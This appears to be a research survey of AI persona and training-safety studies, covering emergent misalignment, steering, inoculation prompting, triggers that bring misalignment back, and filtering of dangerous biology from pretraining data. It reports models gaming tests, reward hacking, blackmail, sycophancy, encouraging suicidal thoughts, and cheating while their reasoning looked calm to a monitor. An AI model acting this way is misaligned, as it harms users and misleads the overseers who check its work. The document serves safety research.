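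Some direct evidence supports this explanation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Turner and colleagues found that training reduces error faster by adjusting persona directions than by learning narrow behaviours. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task to look for a solution that fitted the task equally well but did less broad damage. They found no strong examples, although one may still exist.

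Attempts to reverse the damage also fit the account. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which left 0.1 percent misalignment. Fine-tuning it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice left 0.5 percent. But after longer training, the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. In the example above, health advice would bring p back to zero without changing c.

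A quick recovery can have a simpler explanation, such as a difference in the length of the training answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternately trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to restore its behaviour, and it then stayed aligned even when they trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model a second time.

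### When persona directions form

The easier-route explanation requires the persona direction to exist before the harmful fine-tuning starts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for such directions in 17 versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, saved at different points in its pretraining. It studied four traits: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), impoliteness and humour.

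Chen and colleagues contrasted a model's activations under instructions to show a trait with those under instructions to suppress it. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted the method by describing a character called Alex instead. For evil, they wrote that Alex intends to cause harm and had the model continue a passage about Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. They also gave the model a description of a harmless Alex. A judge model discarded continuations that were incoherent or didn't show the intended trait. The direction for evil is the difference between the mean activations for the remaining evil and harmless continuations.

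The method found these directions after only 0.22 percent of pretraining. They may form even earlier, but the method can't detect them until the model can write coherent text. The early directions were quite different from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, but they could still steer the finished chat model, so post-training doesn't create these directions from nothing. The experiment doesn't show that harmful fine-tuning moves the model along them.

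The effect of steering also varied by trait and model. In OLMo-3, steering towards evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, whereas steering towards humour hardly worked even at the end of pretraining. A second model, Apertus-8B, was easier to steer towards humour, but directions for evil taken from before 13 trillion tokens of its pretraining had almost no effect on its chat version.

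### Does the damage depend on the training data?

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data rather than a switch to an evil persona. Li, Dai and colleagues measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After harmful fine-tuning, models tended to give less evil answers to prompts that were farther away. The correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

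These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best result, so the relationship for individual prompts is probably weaker. They are still evidence against the simplest persona account, in which fine-tuning changes the character equally in every conversation. A more flexible account, in which the prompt affects how strongly the model enacts a persona, could explain them.

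The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues, for instance, rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice. Such changes reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average without changing the content. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. The shared attention heads are therefore weaker evidence of a general mechanism, since all three of Haseeb and Tahir's datasets consisted of advice.

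Reusing one model's misalignment direction in another can backfire. Li and colleagues trained one copy of a model on bad medical advice and another on insecure code. Removing the medical copy's own misalignment direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 percent, but removing the insecure-code copy's direction from it instead raised them to 15.28 percent. Without a random direction for comparison, we can't rule out that the removal simply disrupted the model. Either way, a developer who assumed that there was one general misalignment direction would have more than tripled the model's rate of misaligned answers.

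Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models they had told to be evil. In the prompted models, the correlation between distance and evil answers averaged only −0.08, which they take as evidence that emergent misalignment is not a persona change. But that average includes −0.66 for one model and +0.69 for another, which nearly cancel. The fine-tuned version of the first model had a correlation of −0.65, almost the same as the prompted version, so the comparison doesn't rule out a persona change, at least in that model.

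### The assistant axis

Developers also want to use personas to prevent harm. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the characters that three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters can play. They wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions under each instruction. They discarded answers that didn't fit the role, then averaged each model's activations for each role. Of the thousands of dimensions in the models' activations, between 4 and 19 captured 70 percent of the variation between roles.

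The main dimension was very similar in all three models. It runs from fantastical or dramatic characters to roles like consultant and reviewer, and the default Assistant is near the consultant end. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the other roles. This axis is close to the main dimension. Steering away from the Assistant made models more likely to claim to be human or, at high strengths, to write in a mystical style.

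Models also moved along the axis without steering. They stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, a model drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

To limit drift, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping:

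h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum position along it. Capping is a form of conditional steering because it changes an activation only when its position is below τ. For example, if τ is 5, capping moves an activation at 2 up to 5 but leaves one at 7 unchanged.

Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent in the two models where the researchers tested it, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The harmful prompts told the model to play a harmful character, so they targeted the variable that capping controls. Attacks that don't try to change the persona may be harder to stop. The researchers also used these tests to choose the best settings, so the results would probably be slightly worse on new tests.

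The axis is an imperfect proxy for safety because it measures distance from the Assistant, not how good a character is. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing a demon is more likely to answer harmful requests. Across roles, position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at only 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude. Lu and colleagues applied capping to models that were already trained, so we don't know whether this link would hold if developers rewarded a model for staying close to the Assistant.

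A different persona can also be less sycophantic than the default. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports steering models with directions for critical roles such as sceptic and judge, which the researchers hadn't built to target sycophancy. The best of these directions was 68 percent as effective as a purpose-built direction at reducing measured sycophancy in one model, and 98 percent as effective in another. The sceptic and judge directions introduced no errors on a set of 16 facts. The study measured few other behaviours, so it doesn't show that a critical persona is safer overall.

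### Emotion representations

A cause shared by many behaviours can be narrower than a whole persona. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for 171 emotion words. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in neutral text, to make the directions depend less on features unrelated to emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

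The researchers first tested whether these directions affect what the model says it prefers. They had it choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities and measured the activation of each emotion direction as the model read about an activity. Activation along the "blissful" direction had a correlation of 0.71 with preference, and "hostile" had one of −0.74. They then steered with 35 of the directions on half of the activities, as the model read about them. Directions that better predicted preferences also changed them more when steered, with a correlation of 0.85 between predictive strength and steering effect. Observational data were a good guide to the effect of intervening here, but not for the direction Walsh and Barkett tested on bets.

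Steering a model along emotion directions also changed harmful behaviour. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that adding the "desperate" direction made the model cheat more often on programming tasks and adding "calm" made it cheat less. The model steered towards desperation sometimes cheated while its written reasoning looked methodical and calm, so a monitor looking for emotional language would have missed the cause. Anthropic suggests that strengthening representations of calm could reduce this kind of cheating. Sofroniew and colleagues also report effects on blackmail and sycophancy, but all these results come from one model.

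### Traits that resist steering

If persona directions controlled behaviour in general, steering should work for most traits in most models. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two open models. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100, with and without steering. The paper classed a trait as natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained at most 10 points with it, and as steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. It classed the rest as intractable, including any trait for which the method couldn't produce a usable direction.

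| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b gave very similar results on traits related to how a therapist should behave and to carrying out tasks. They differed most on 19 general traits, such as optimism, anger and sarcasm. Five of these were intractable in gpt-oss-20b, but none were in Qwen3-8B. Developers therefore can't assume that a persona intervention that works in one model will work in another.

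Natural traits, such as being ethical and collaborative, gained little from steering, partly because they were already near the top of the scale. Zeng and colleagues steered only towards each trait, so the results don't show how easily steering could reduce these traits. gpt-oss-20b was also the judge, which may have affected its own scores, although a second judge gave similar results on the three traits they checked.

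When the researchers steered Qwen3-8B towards two steerable traits at once, the traits sometimes also interfered with each other, and both appeared less strongly than they did alone. This never happened when one trait in the pair was natural.

Extracting a direction for evil from gpt-oss-20b failed because the model refused to write the evil answers that the method needs. But Zeng and colleagues could still steer the model towards evil with a direction taken from a fine-tuned version of it. When a developer can't extract a direction for a harmful trait, that may only mean the model refuses to demonstrate the trait on request.

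## Why can eliciting a bad trait during training reduce it afterwards?

To make a model flatter users less, a developer can subtract the sycophancy direction from its activations while it generates text. When fine-tuning on data that contain sycophantic answers, the developer can instead add the direction, which can leave the model less sycophantic once the developer stops adding it.

Beckmann and Butlin point out that some fine-tuning amounts to adding a fixed vector to the activations, which helps explain why eliciting a bad trait during training can reduce it afterwards. If the developer already supplies that vector during training, the weights need to change less to produce the same effect.

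Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in their work on persona directions, applies this idea. The developer finds a direction for the unwanted trait, adds a multiple of it at one layer throughout fine-tuning, and removes it afterwards. In inoculation prompting, the developer instead puts an instruction that asks for the trait in front of the training examples, leaves the answers unchanged, and removes the instruction after fine-tuning. Both methods are meant for data that teach something useful and something harmful at once, when the two are difficult or impossible to separate.

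### A smaller gap to learn

In a hypothetical example, the training answers score 90 out of 100 for a bad trait and the model scores 5, so ordinary fine-tuning has a gap of 85 to close. If a prompt that asks for the trait raises the model's score to 60 before fine-tuning, then fine-tuning with that prompt has a gap of only 30 to close.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a formula for what remains when the developer removes the prompt:

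change without the prompt = k × (level in the data − level the prompt elicits before training)

The factor k measures how much of the learned change carries over from the training context to ordinary use. If k = 1, all of it does, and the trait ends at 35 instead of 90. If k = 0.5, the trait ends at 20.

A low k also holds back whatever the developer wants to teach. Suppose the same data show a good trait at 80, the model starts at 20, and the prompt doesn't affect it:

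| Level without the prompt | Bad trait | Good trait |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 20 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 90 | 80 |
| After inoculation, k = 1 | 35 | 80 |
| After inoculation, k = 0.5 | 20 | 50 |

A developer who measured only the bad trait would prefer the last row, even though that model gained only half of the improvement in the good trait.

The formula also predicts over-inoculation. If the prompt raises the bad trait to 95, the gap is −5, and training pushes the trait below where it started. Wichers and colleagues saw one such case when they tested the formula on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Over 32 comparisons, k was usually close to 1. When they trained the model on playful, brief answers with a prompt asking for brevity, it learned almost all of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. But when the data were empathetic and playful, a prompt asking for playfulness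 also stopped the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic and the prompt had closed both gaps.

The formula assumes that training succeeds fully in the context where it takes place. In the invented example, the trained model should therefore show the bad trait at 90 whenever someone puts the prompt back, up from 60 before training. So even if inoculation works as intended, it can make the trait stronger under the prompt.

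### The first experiments

Two groups published the method in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the answers to simple maths problems in capitalized Spanish and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. After training with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered other questions in English and often used capitals, though less than when it was trained without the prompt. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

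They also used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" against emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on each of three datasets, including one that contained only odd tastes in art and music. The models trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code when the prompt was absent, so inoculation had stopped the insecure coding from spreading to other behavior but hadn't removed it. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7 percent to between 0.2 and 0.3 percent in three models with 6.9 billion parameters.

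Wichers and colleagues worked with smaller open models and four kinds of flawed data. In one dataset, every solution to a programming problem cheated by returning the exact value that the visible test expected. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model still solved more problems correctly than before training, probably because it learned to follow instructions and write valid code. The other datasets taught models to agree with users about maths, to write toxic replies on Reddit, and to rate restaurants higher if the review mentioned ambiance.

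The wording of the prompt mattered a lot. In the maths task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Training with prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less afterwards, but mostly didn't stop it from agreeing with wrong answers. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt about writing code did not reduce emergent misalignment unless it mentioned that the code had errors.

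If the gap explanation is right, a developer can choose a prompt by checking how strongly it elicits the trait before training. In four tests by Wichers and colleagues, prompts that elicited the trait more strongly before training tended to protect against it better afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth test, none of the prompts made the model cheat before training, yet training with them still reduced cheating. The formula doesn't explain this result. The model was a base model that was also learning to follow instructions, so it may have begun to obey the prompts partway through training.

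A lower sycophancy score can also be misleading. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that, on a rebuilt version of the maths task, inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake. A developer who wants honest answers needs the model to reject the false claim and give the right answer, but the score only counts how often the model agrees with the user.

### How steering can overshoot

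*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting on Qwen2.5-7B. After fine-tuning on openly malicious answers, the undefended model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil. Steering reduced this to 33.3 and inoculation to 31.6, but both also weakened the learning of a harmless trait. When the malicious answers were also in capitals, the undefended model wrote 99 percent of its text in capitals, while the defended models wrote only 51 and 55 percent. Stronger settings blocked nearly all of the evil, but also the capitals.

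The gap explanation fits the inoculation prompts better than it fits steering. Before any training, the prompts lowered the model's prediction error on the malicious answers from 3.70 to 3.36, so less remained to learn. Steering at the strength used above raised the error to 3.97.

Overshooting can explain why steering still worked. In the invented example, suppose the developer's vector adds 100 points to a model that starts at 5. The total is 15 points above the level that fits the data, so training lowers the model's own level. Measurements by Grant and colleagues showed that training pushed the activations towards evil without a defence, away from evil with steering, and hardly at all with inoculation.

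The error and the push are two aspects of the same thing. If L is the total error, ε the steering strength, v the direction and h_t the activation at token t, then

dL/dε = Σ_t (∂L/∂h_t) · v

Training moves activations against ∂L/∂h_t, so it also pushes them towards the trait while more steering lowers the error, and away from the trait once more steering raises it. In the experiment, the error was lowest at a steering strength of 0.75, but protection kept improving at higher strengths, with evil scores of 63.3 at strength 1 and 2.8 at strength 9. A random vector of the same size raised the error almost as much without protecting the model, so overshooting isn't the only reason for the higher error.

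Steering can reverse training's push towards a trait, so it can also weaken a trait the model already has. Grant and colleagues trained a model to be evil, then continued training it on the same data. Its evil score ended 61 points lower with steering than without a defence, whereas their usual set of three inoculation prompts made less than one point of difference.

They then forced the push to point away from evil throughout one pass over the malicious data, which gave a score of 0.5 instead of 90. Forcing it towards evil on harmless data gave 97.7, so the direction of the push affects what the model learns. But when they removed this part of the push from steered training, the steering still gave some protection, and removing it from inoculated training made no difference. It therefore explains part of steering's effect and little of inoculation's. Changes in the push also don't reliably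 predict how much a trait will fall, since steering against hallucination changed the push strongly but lowered the trait only from 99.3 to 86.0.

### Traits that return under a trigger

An inoculation prompt might appear to work only because the model never sees it again after training. If the model learns to show the trait only when the prompt is present, the trait will be missing from any test without the prompt, and k in the formula will be low. Riché and Warncke argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that even a fixed prompt unrelated to the trait can have this effect, and that it can suppress good traits along with bad ones. When they varied the wording of the inoculation prompt during training, both the good trait and the bad trait carried over more to ordinary use.

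This can't be the whole explanation. In the tests by Grant and colleagues, random and neutral prompts left the evil score at 95 percent or more of its undefended level. A prompt that elicits the trait therefore does something that an arbitrary cue doesn't. How much each effect contributes probably varies with the data and the training method.

When the trait becomes conditional, its triggers can be hard to guess. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The model behaved well without a system prompt, but became misaligned again under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned under these prompts.

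In another experiment, the researchers added 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography to the training data, all in an unusual format. Asked its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31 percent of the time. They then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them rarely or never made the claim without a system prompt. With the training prompt restored, those nine made it almost every time, so inoculation had left them worse than the undefended model in that context. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in some of them. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona completely, except under prompts worded very similarly to it, so these results don't establish that inoculation usually fails this way, only that it can.

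An instruction can trigger the behaviour it forbids. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts bring a trait back most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. This similarity predicted the trait's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The finding is only a correlation, from two sizes of one model family, and nobody has yet changed the internal state to test whether that brings the trait back.

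An invented word used as the cue can still trigger misalignment later. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught a model a new token that marked unsafe training contexts. Using the token in a prompt raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51, and prompts that negated it often had a similar effect. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the trigger by using the inoculation prompt only for examples that contain the bad trait and pairing clean examples with neutral, unrelated and negated prompts. This requires knowing which examples are clean, but it gives the model examples in which a similar-looking prompt goes with good behaviour.

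### A test in reinforcement learning

Both October 2025 papers used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed answers. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested inoculation in reinforcement learning. Their models had learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring to get a high score, and had become misaligned more broadly. Dubiński and colleagues report that telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable reduced this misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and that Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude.

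The reduction depended on how Anthropic applied the prompt. When the researchers instead added the prompt to finished transcripts and fine-tuned a model on them, this didn't prevent misalignment, particularly in tests where the model acted as an agent. Dubiński and colleagues suggest several reasons why reinforcement learning might work better. The model writes its own answers with the prompt in its context, so the prompt already accounts for much of its behaviour. The model also reasons before answering, and in that reasoning it can give an innocent explanation for the behaviour.

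They tested both ideas in supervised fine-tuning on deliberately wrong trivia answers. Under the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies 11.6 percent of the time when it was trained on its own answers and 21.6 percent when it was trained on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1 percent when the training data included reasoning as well as answers and 6.3 percent when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same data. Neither change eliminated the problem, and they didn't test for triggers after full reinforcement learning.

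Mallen, a co-author of the paper by Wichers and colleagues, points out that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning on fixed answers needed prompts that described the exact misbehaviour. This is probably because a general prompt can elicit a different kind of cheating from the kind in a fixed dataset, so fine-tuning still has to teach the model the dataset's kind. In reinforcement learning, any cheating that gets rewarded is cheating the model produced in response to the prompt.

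Researchers disagree somewhat about why permission to hack helps. One explanation is that it teaches the model that hacking is compatible with being a good assistant. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this by training a model on synthetic documents that expressed this belief. The model then endorsed the belief much more often, even when challenged in debate, but this didn't protect it from becoming misaligned when it learned to hack. An inoculation prompt with a similar message brought misalignment close to the level of models that never hacked. The stated belief was therefore a proxy that the researchers could change without changing the target. A project member's comment on the blog post *Inoculation prompting* offers an explanation closer to the formula, in which the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen the hacking persona.

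### Inoculation adapters

Some traits are hard to elicit with a prompt because the model refuses or lacks the ability. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model or remove. They first train one adapter on examples of the bad trait alone. They attach it, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. Then they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

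They compared this with four other methods on nine combinations of a good and a bad trait. In three of these, prompts couldn't elicit the bad trait. One dataset contained French text in a letter-shifting cipher, and they wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting didn't stop the model from learning the cipher, but the adapters largely did. The adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce it on request.

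The basic adapter suppressed bad traits more than inoculation prompting did on average, but it preserved less of the good ones. Two variants that let training adjust the adapter's strength preserved more of the good traits but suppressed the bad ones less. The confidence intervals are wide, so we don't know how large the overall advantage is. A random adapter of the same size gave almost no protection, which supports the idea that the adapter has to carry the trait. An adapter for an unrelated trait gave some protection, so part of the effect may again come from the model associating what it learns with the adapter's presence.

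A discarded adapter leaves no phrase in the training data that could later act as a trigger. Riché and colleagues tried negated, similar-looking and related prompts on three of the nine combinations. These often brought the trait back after inoculation prompting but not after training with the basic adapter. An automated search for other triggers also found none, but it covered only 20 conversations per model. Preventative steering may share some of this advantage, since *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* reports that steering left less sycophancy under the inoculation prompt than inoculation did.

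### Side effects of preventative steering

Chen and Arditi's *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* examined the method's side effects on harmless data and recommended it because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether it also preserved refusal. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught either hallucination or sycophancy, and steered with the matching direction at strengths from 0 to 3. On HarmBench, they measured attack success, the share of harmful requests for which the model produced what the attacker wanted.

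| Trait in the data | Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strongest steering | Trait score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
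| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

Without steering, all the trait scores were between 89 and 100 percent. Steering against hallucination had a much larger effect on refusal than on hallucination. Most of the change in refusal came at low steering strengths, where the models still hallucinated more than 96 percent of the time. By contrast, steering Llama against sycophancy greatly reduced sycophancy and made the model somewhat easier to attack.

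MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points as the strength changed, so a developer who checked only capability would have missed both effects. A single safety test wouldn't have been enough either, because steering Qwen2.5-14B against sycophancy left its HarmBench results unchanged but raised its compliance with XSTest's unsafe requests from 42 to 59 percent.

The large improvements may mostly come from preventing damage that the fine-tuning data would otherwise cause. Models fine-tuned on the hallucination data were far easier to attack than those fine-tuned on the sycophancy data, which suggests that the hallucination data weakened refusal. Those data probably taught the models to answer everything, including questions they should have declined. If the hallucination direction contains some of that willingness to answer, adding the direction during training would keep the weights from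 learning that willingness, and the models would still refuse.

Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes, including the rise from 8.2 to 11.9 percent, could be due to chance. The audit also didn't report how often the models refused harmless requests, so some of the apparent gain in safety could be over-refusal.

### Comparison with a KL penalty

A developer can also limit side effects without eliciting the trait. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways to do this, though not inoculation or preventative steering. Each method could use a small set of examples of good behaviour, less than a quarter the size of the training data. One was a KL penalty, which here discourages the model from changing its outputs on those examples while leaving it free to learn from the rest.

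In the first test, Qwen3-8B learned from harmful medical advice, and the aim was to keep the harm within medicine. Adding about 300 good examples to the training data didn't help. Giving those examples more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the task. The two best compromises were a KL penalty on similar data and direct preference optimization. In the second test, a small model learned maths from data that also made it sycophantic. The KL penalty did well again, but gradient projection, which removes the part of each training update that would affect the good examples, worked best. The differences in this second test were uncertain because results varied a lot between training runs.

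The KL penalty did best overall in this benchmark but came last among the methods that Riché and colleagues compared with their adapters. They applied it to neutral text instead of examples of good behaviour, which may have weakened it. Their goal also differed from that of the medical test, where a method succeeds if it stops the training from affecting anything outside medicine, as a KL penalty does. Riché and colleagues wanted the good trait to spread to new situations without the bad one, and a penalty on all change holds back both.

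Inoculation and preventative steering require the developer to know which trait the data will teach. A KL penalty works without naming the trait, but it requires examples close to the situations where the trait would appear. In the sycophancy test, only examples about the same kind of maths problem prevented sycophancy on those problems, and corrections of mistakes about capital cities did not.

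## When does filtering or adding training data make a model safer?

Inoculation and preventative steering leave flawed training data in place. Developers can also remove or add training documents.

Changing what a model knows is different from changing what it is disposed to do. A chatbot that tells someone how to grow a dangerous virus has to know the steps and be willing to explain them. Removing text from the training data can affect both, but so far its effects on knowledge have lasted better.

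### Removing knowledge of dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter meant to keep them from learning facts related to biological weapons. For safety, they measured the filter's effect with questions about fairly harmless facts from the same fields, such as virology.

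The filter had two stages. A keyword search first passed every document with fewer than two suspicious terms, which was over 90 percent of the documents. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it labeled as being about the unwanted topics. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents.

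The filtered models did no better than chance on the biology questions when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options. They showed no apparent loss on tests of other subjects or common sense. Ordinary multiple-choice questions were a less reliable measure. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original four-option test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

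Filtering's main advantage is that it is harder to undo by fine-tuning, which anyone can do to a model whose weights are public. Earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, while the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the unwanted topics. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on dangerous topics. The same fine-tuning didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of those topics.

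O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps take little computation, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computation. But some of the data an attacker needs may look harmless. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes work in which fine-tuning open models on harmless answers from safeguarded commercial models closed up to 71 percent of the gap in harmful capability.

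Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no tested defence withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

The researchers also tried adding false information by having another model rewrite biology papers to be wrong. This didn't improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics. The researchers suspect that the false papers still taught the models enough about biology to guess better on the test.

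Newer methods aim to remove dangerous text while keeping more of the useful text. According to the same newsletter, filtering individual tokens works better than filtering whole documents. Anthropic has developed a method that confines dangerous knowledge to some of a model's weights, which developers can delete after training.

### Why toxicity is different

In earlier studies, researchers filtered toxic and harmful text from pretraining data, then gave the models safety training. Some of these models were easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. One explanation was that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this explanation applies to dispositions, such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, but not to precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents.

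Filtering can keep a model from learning details that appear in few documents and are hard to infer from the rest. If only 200 documents in a training set explain a certain laboratory technique, a filter that catches 190 of them leaves very little to learn from, and the model is unlikely to work out the missing details for itself. Filtering is less effective against insults, because a model can put one together from ordinary vocabulary, descriptions of arguments and examples of angry people, which appear in millions of documents that no filter would remove. Complying with a harmful request requires even less specific material, since the model has learned to answer questions in general.

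The filtered documents are nearly the only cause of the knowledge, but just one of many causes of the disposition. O'Brien and colleagues offer their explanation as speculation. They didn't filter both kinds of text in the same way and compare the results.

### Adding toxic text

If a model needs to represent toxicity to avoid it, adding toxic text to its training data might eventually make it less toxic. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The training data for each version contained the same amount of clean web text, plus enough posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, to make up between 0 and 25 percent of the total.

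They then steered each model away from toxicity at 30 of its attention heads. An automatic classifier rated the toxicity of the models' text from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured each model's error in predicting ordinary web text, to see how much steering damaged the models.

| Intervention | Toxicity, clean data | Prediction error, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Prediction error, 10% 4chan |
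|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction not to be toxic | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, training on 4chan posts made the model more toxic. Weak steering reversed the order, because it lowered the clean model's toxicity score by only 5 points and the 4chan model's by 33. The bottom row exaggerates the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering did more damage to that model. Comparing settings with similar prediction error is fairer, and the 4chan model still does much better. For example, it scores 8.2 with medium steering, while the clean model scores 19.8 with strong steering.

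The benefit was largest when about 10 percent of the data came from 4chan. With more, the steered models became more toxic, though still less toxic than the steered model trained on clean data. Other kinds of training gave mixed results. After direct preference optimization, toxicity was 38.9 for the model trained on clean data and 27.5 for the one trained on 10 percent 4chan data. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference was much smaller, at 39.3 and 37.6. Li and colleagues warn that the best share of 4chan data will differ between models, and they tested only small models and one source of toxic text.

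### A clearer representation of toxicity

The proposed mechanism depends on how a model fits many concepts into a limited number of dimensions. If there are more concepts than dimensions, their directions have to overlap. For a concept whose direction v_i has length 1, Li and colleagues measure the overlap with the closest other concept:

overlap of concept i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Three evenly spaced directions in a plane each overlap with the others by 0.5. If the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with a direction for medical vocabulary, then moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units along the medical direction. Steering a model with a rarely used, crowded concept is therefore likely to damage something else.

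In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others. As the researchers added more examples of it, its overlap fell towards the average. They expect toxicity to behave the same way, because training on clean text does little to make a model represent toxicity in its own direction.

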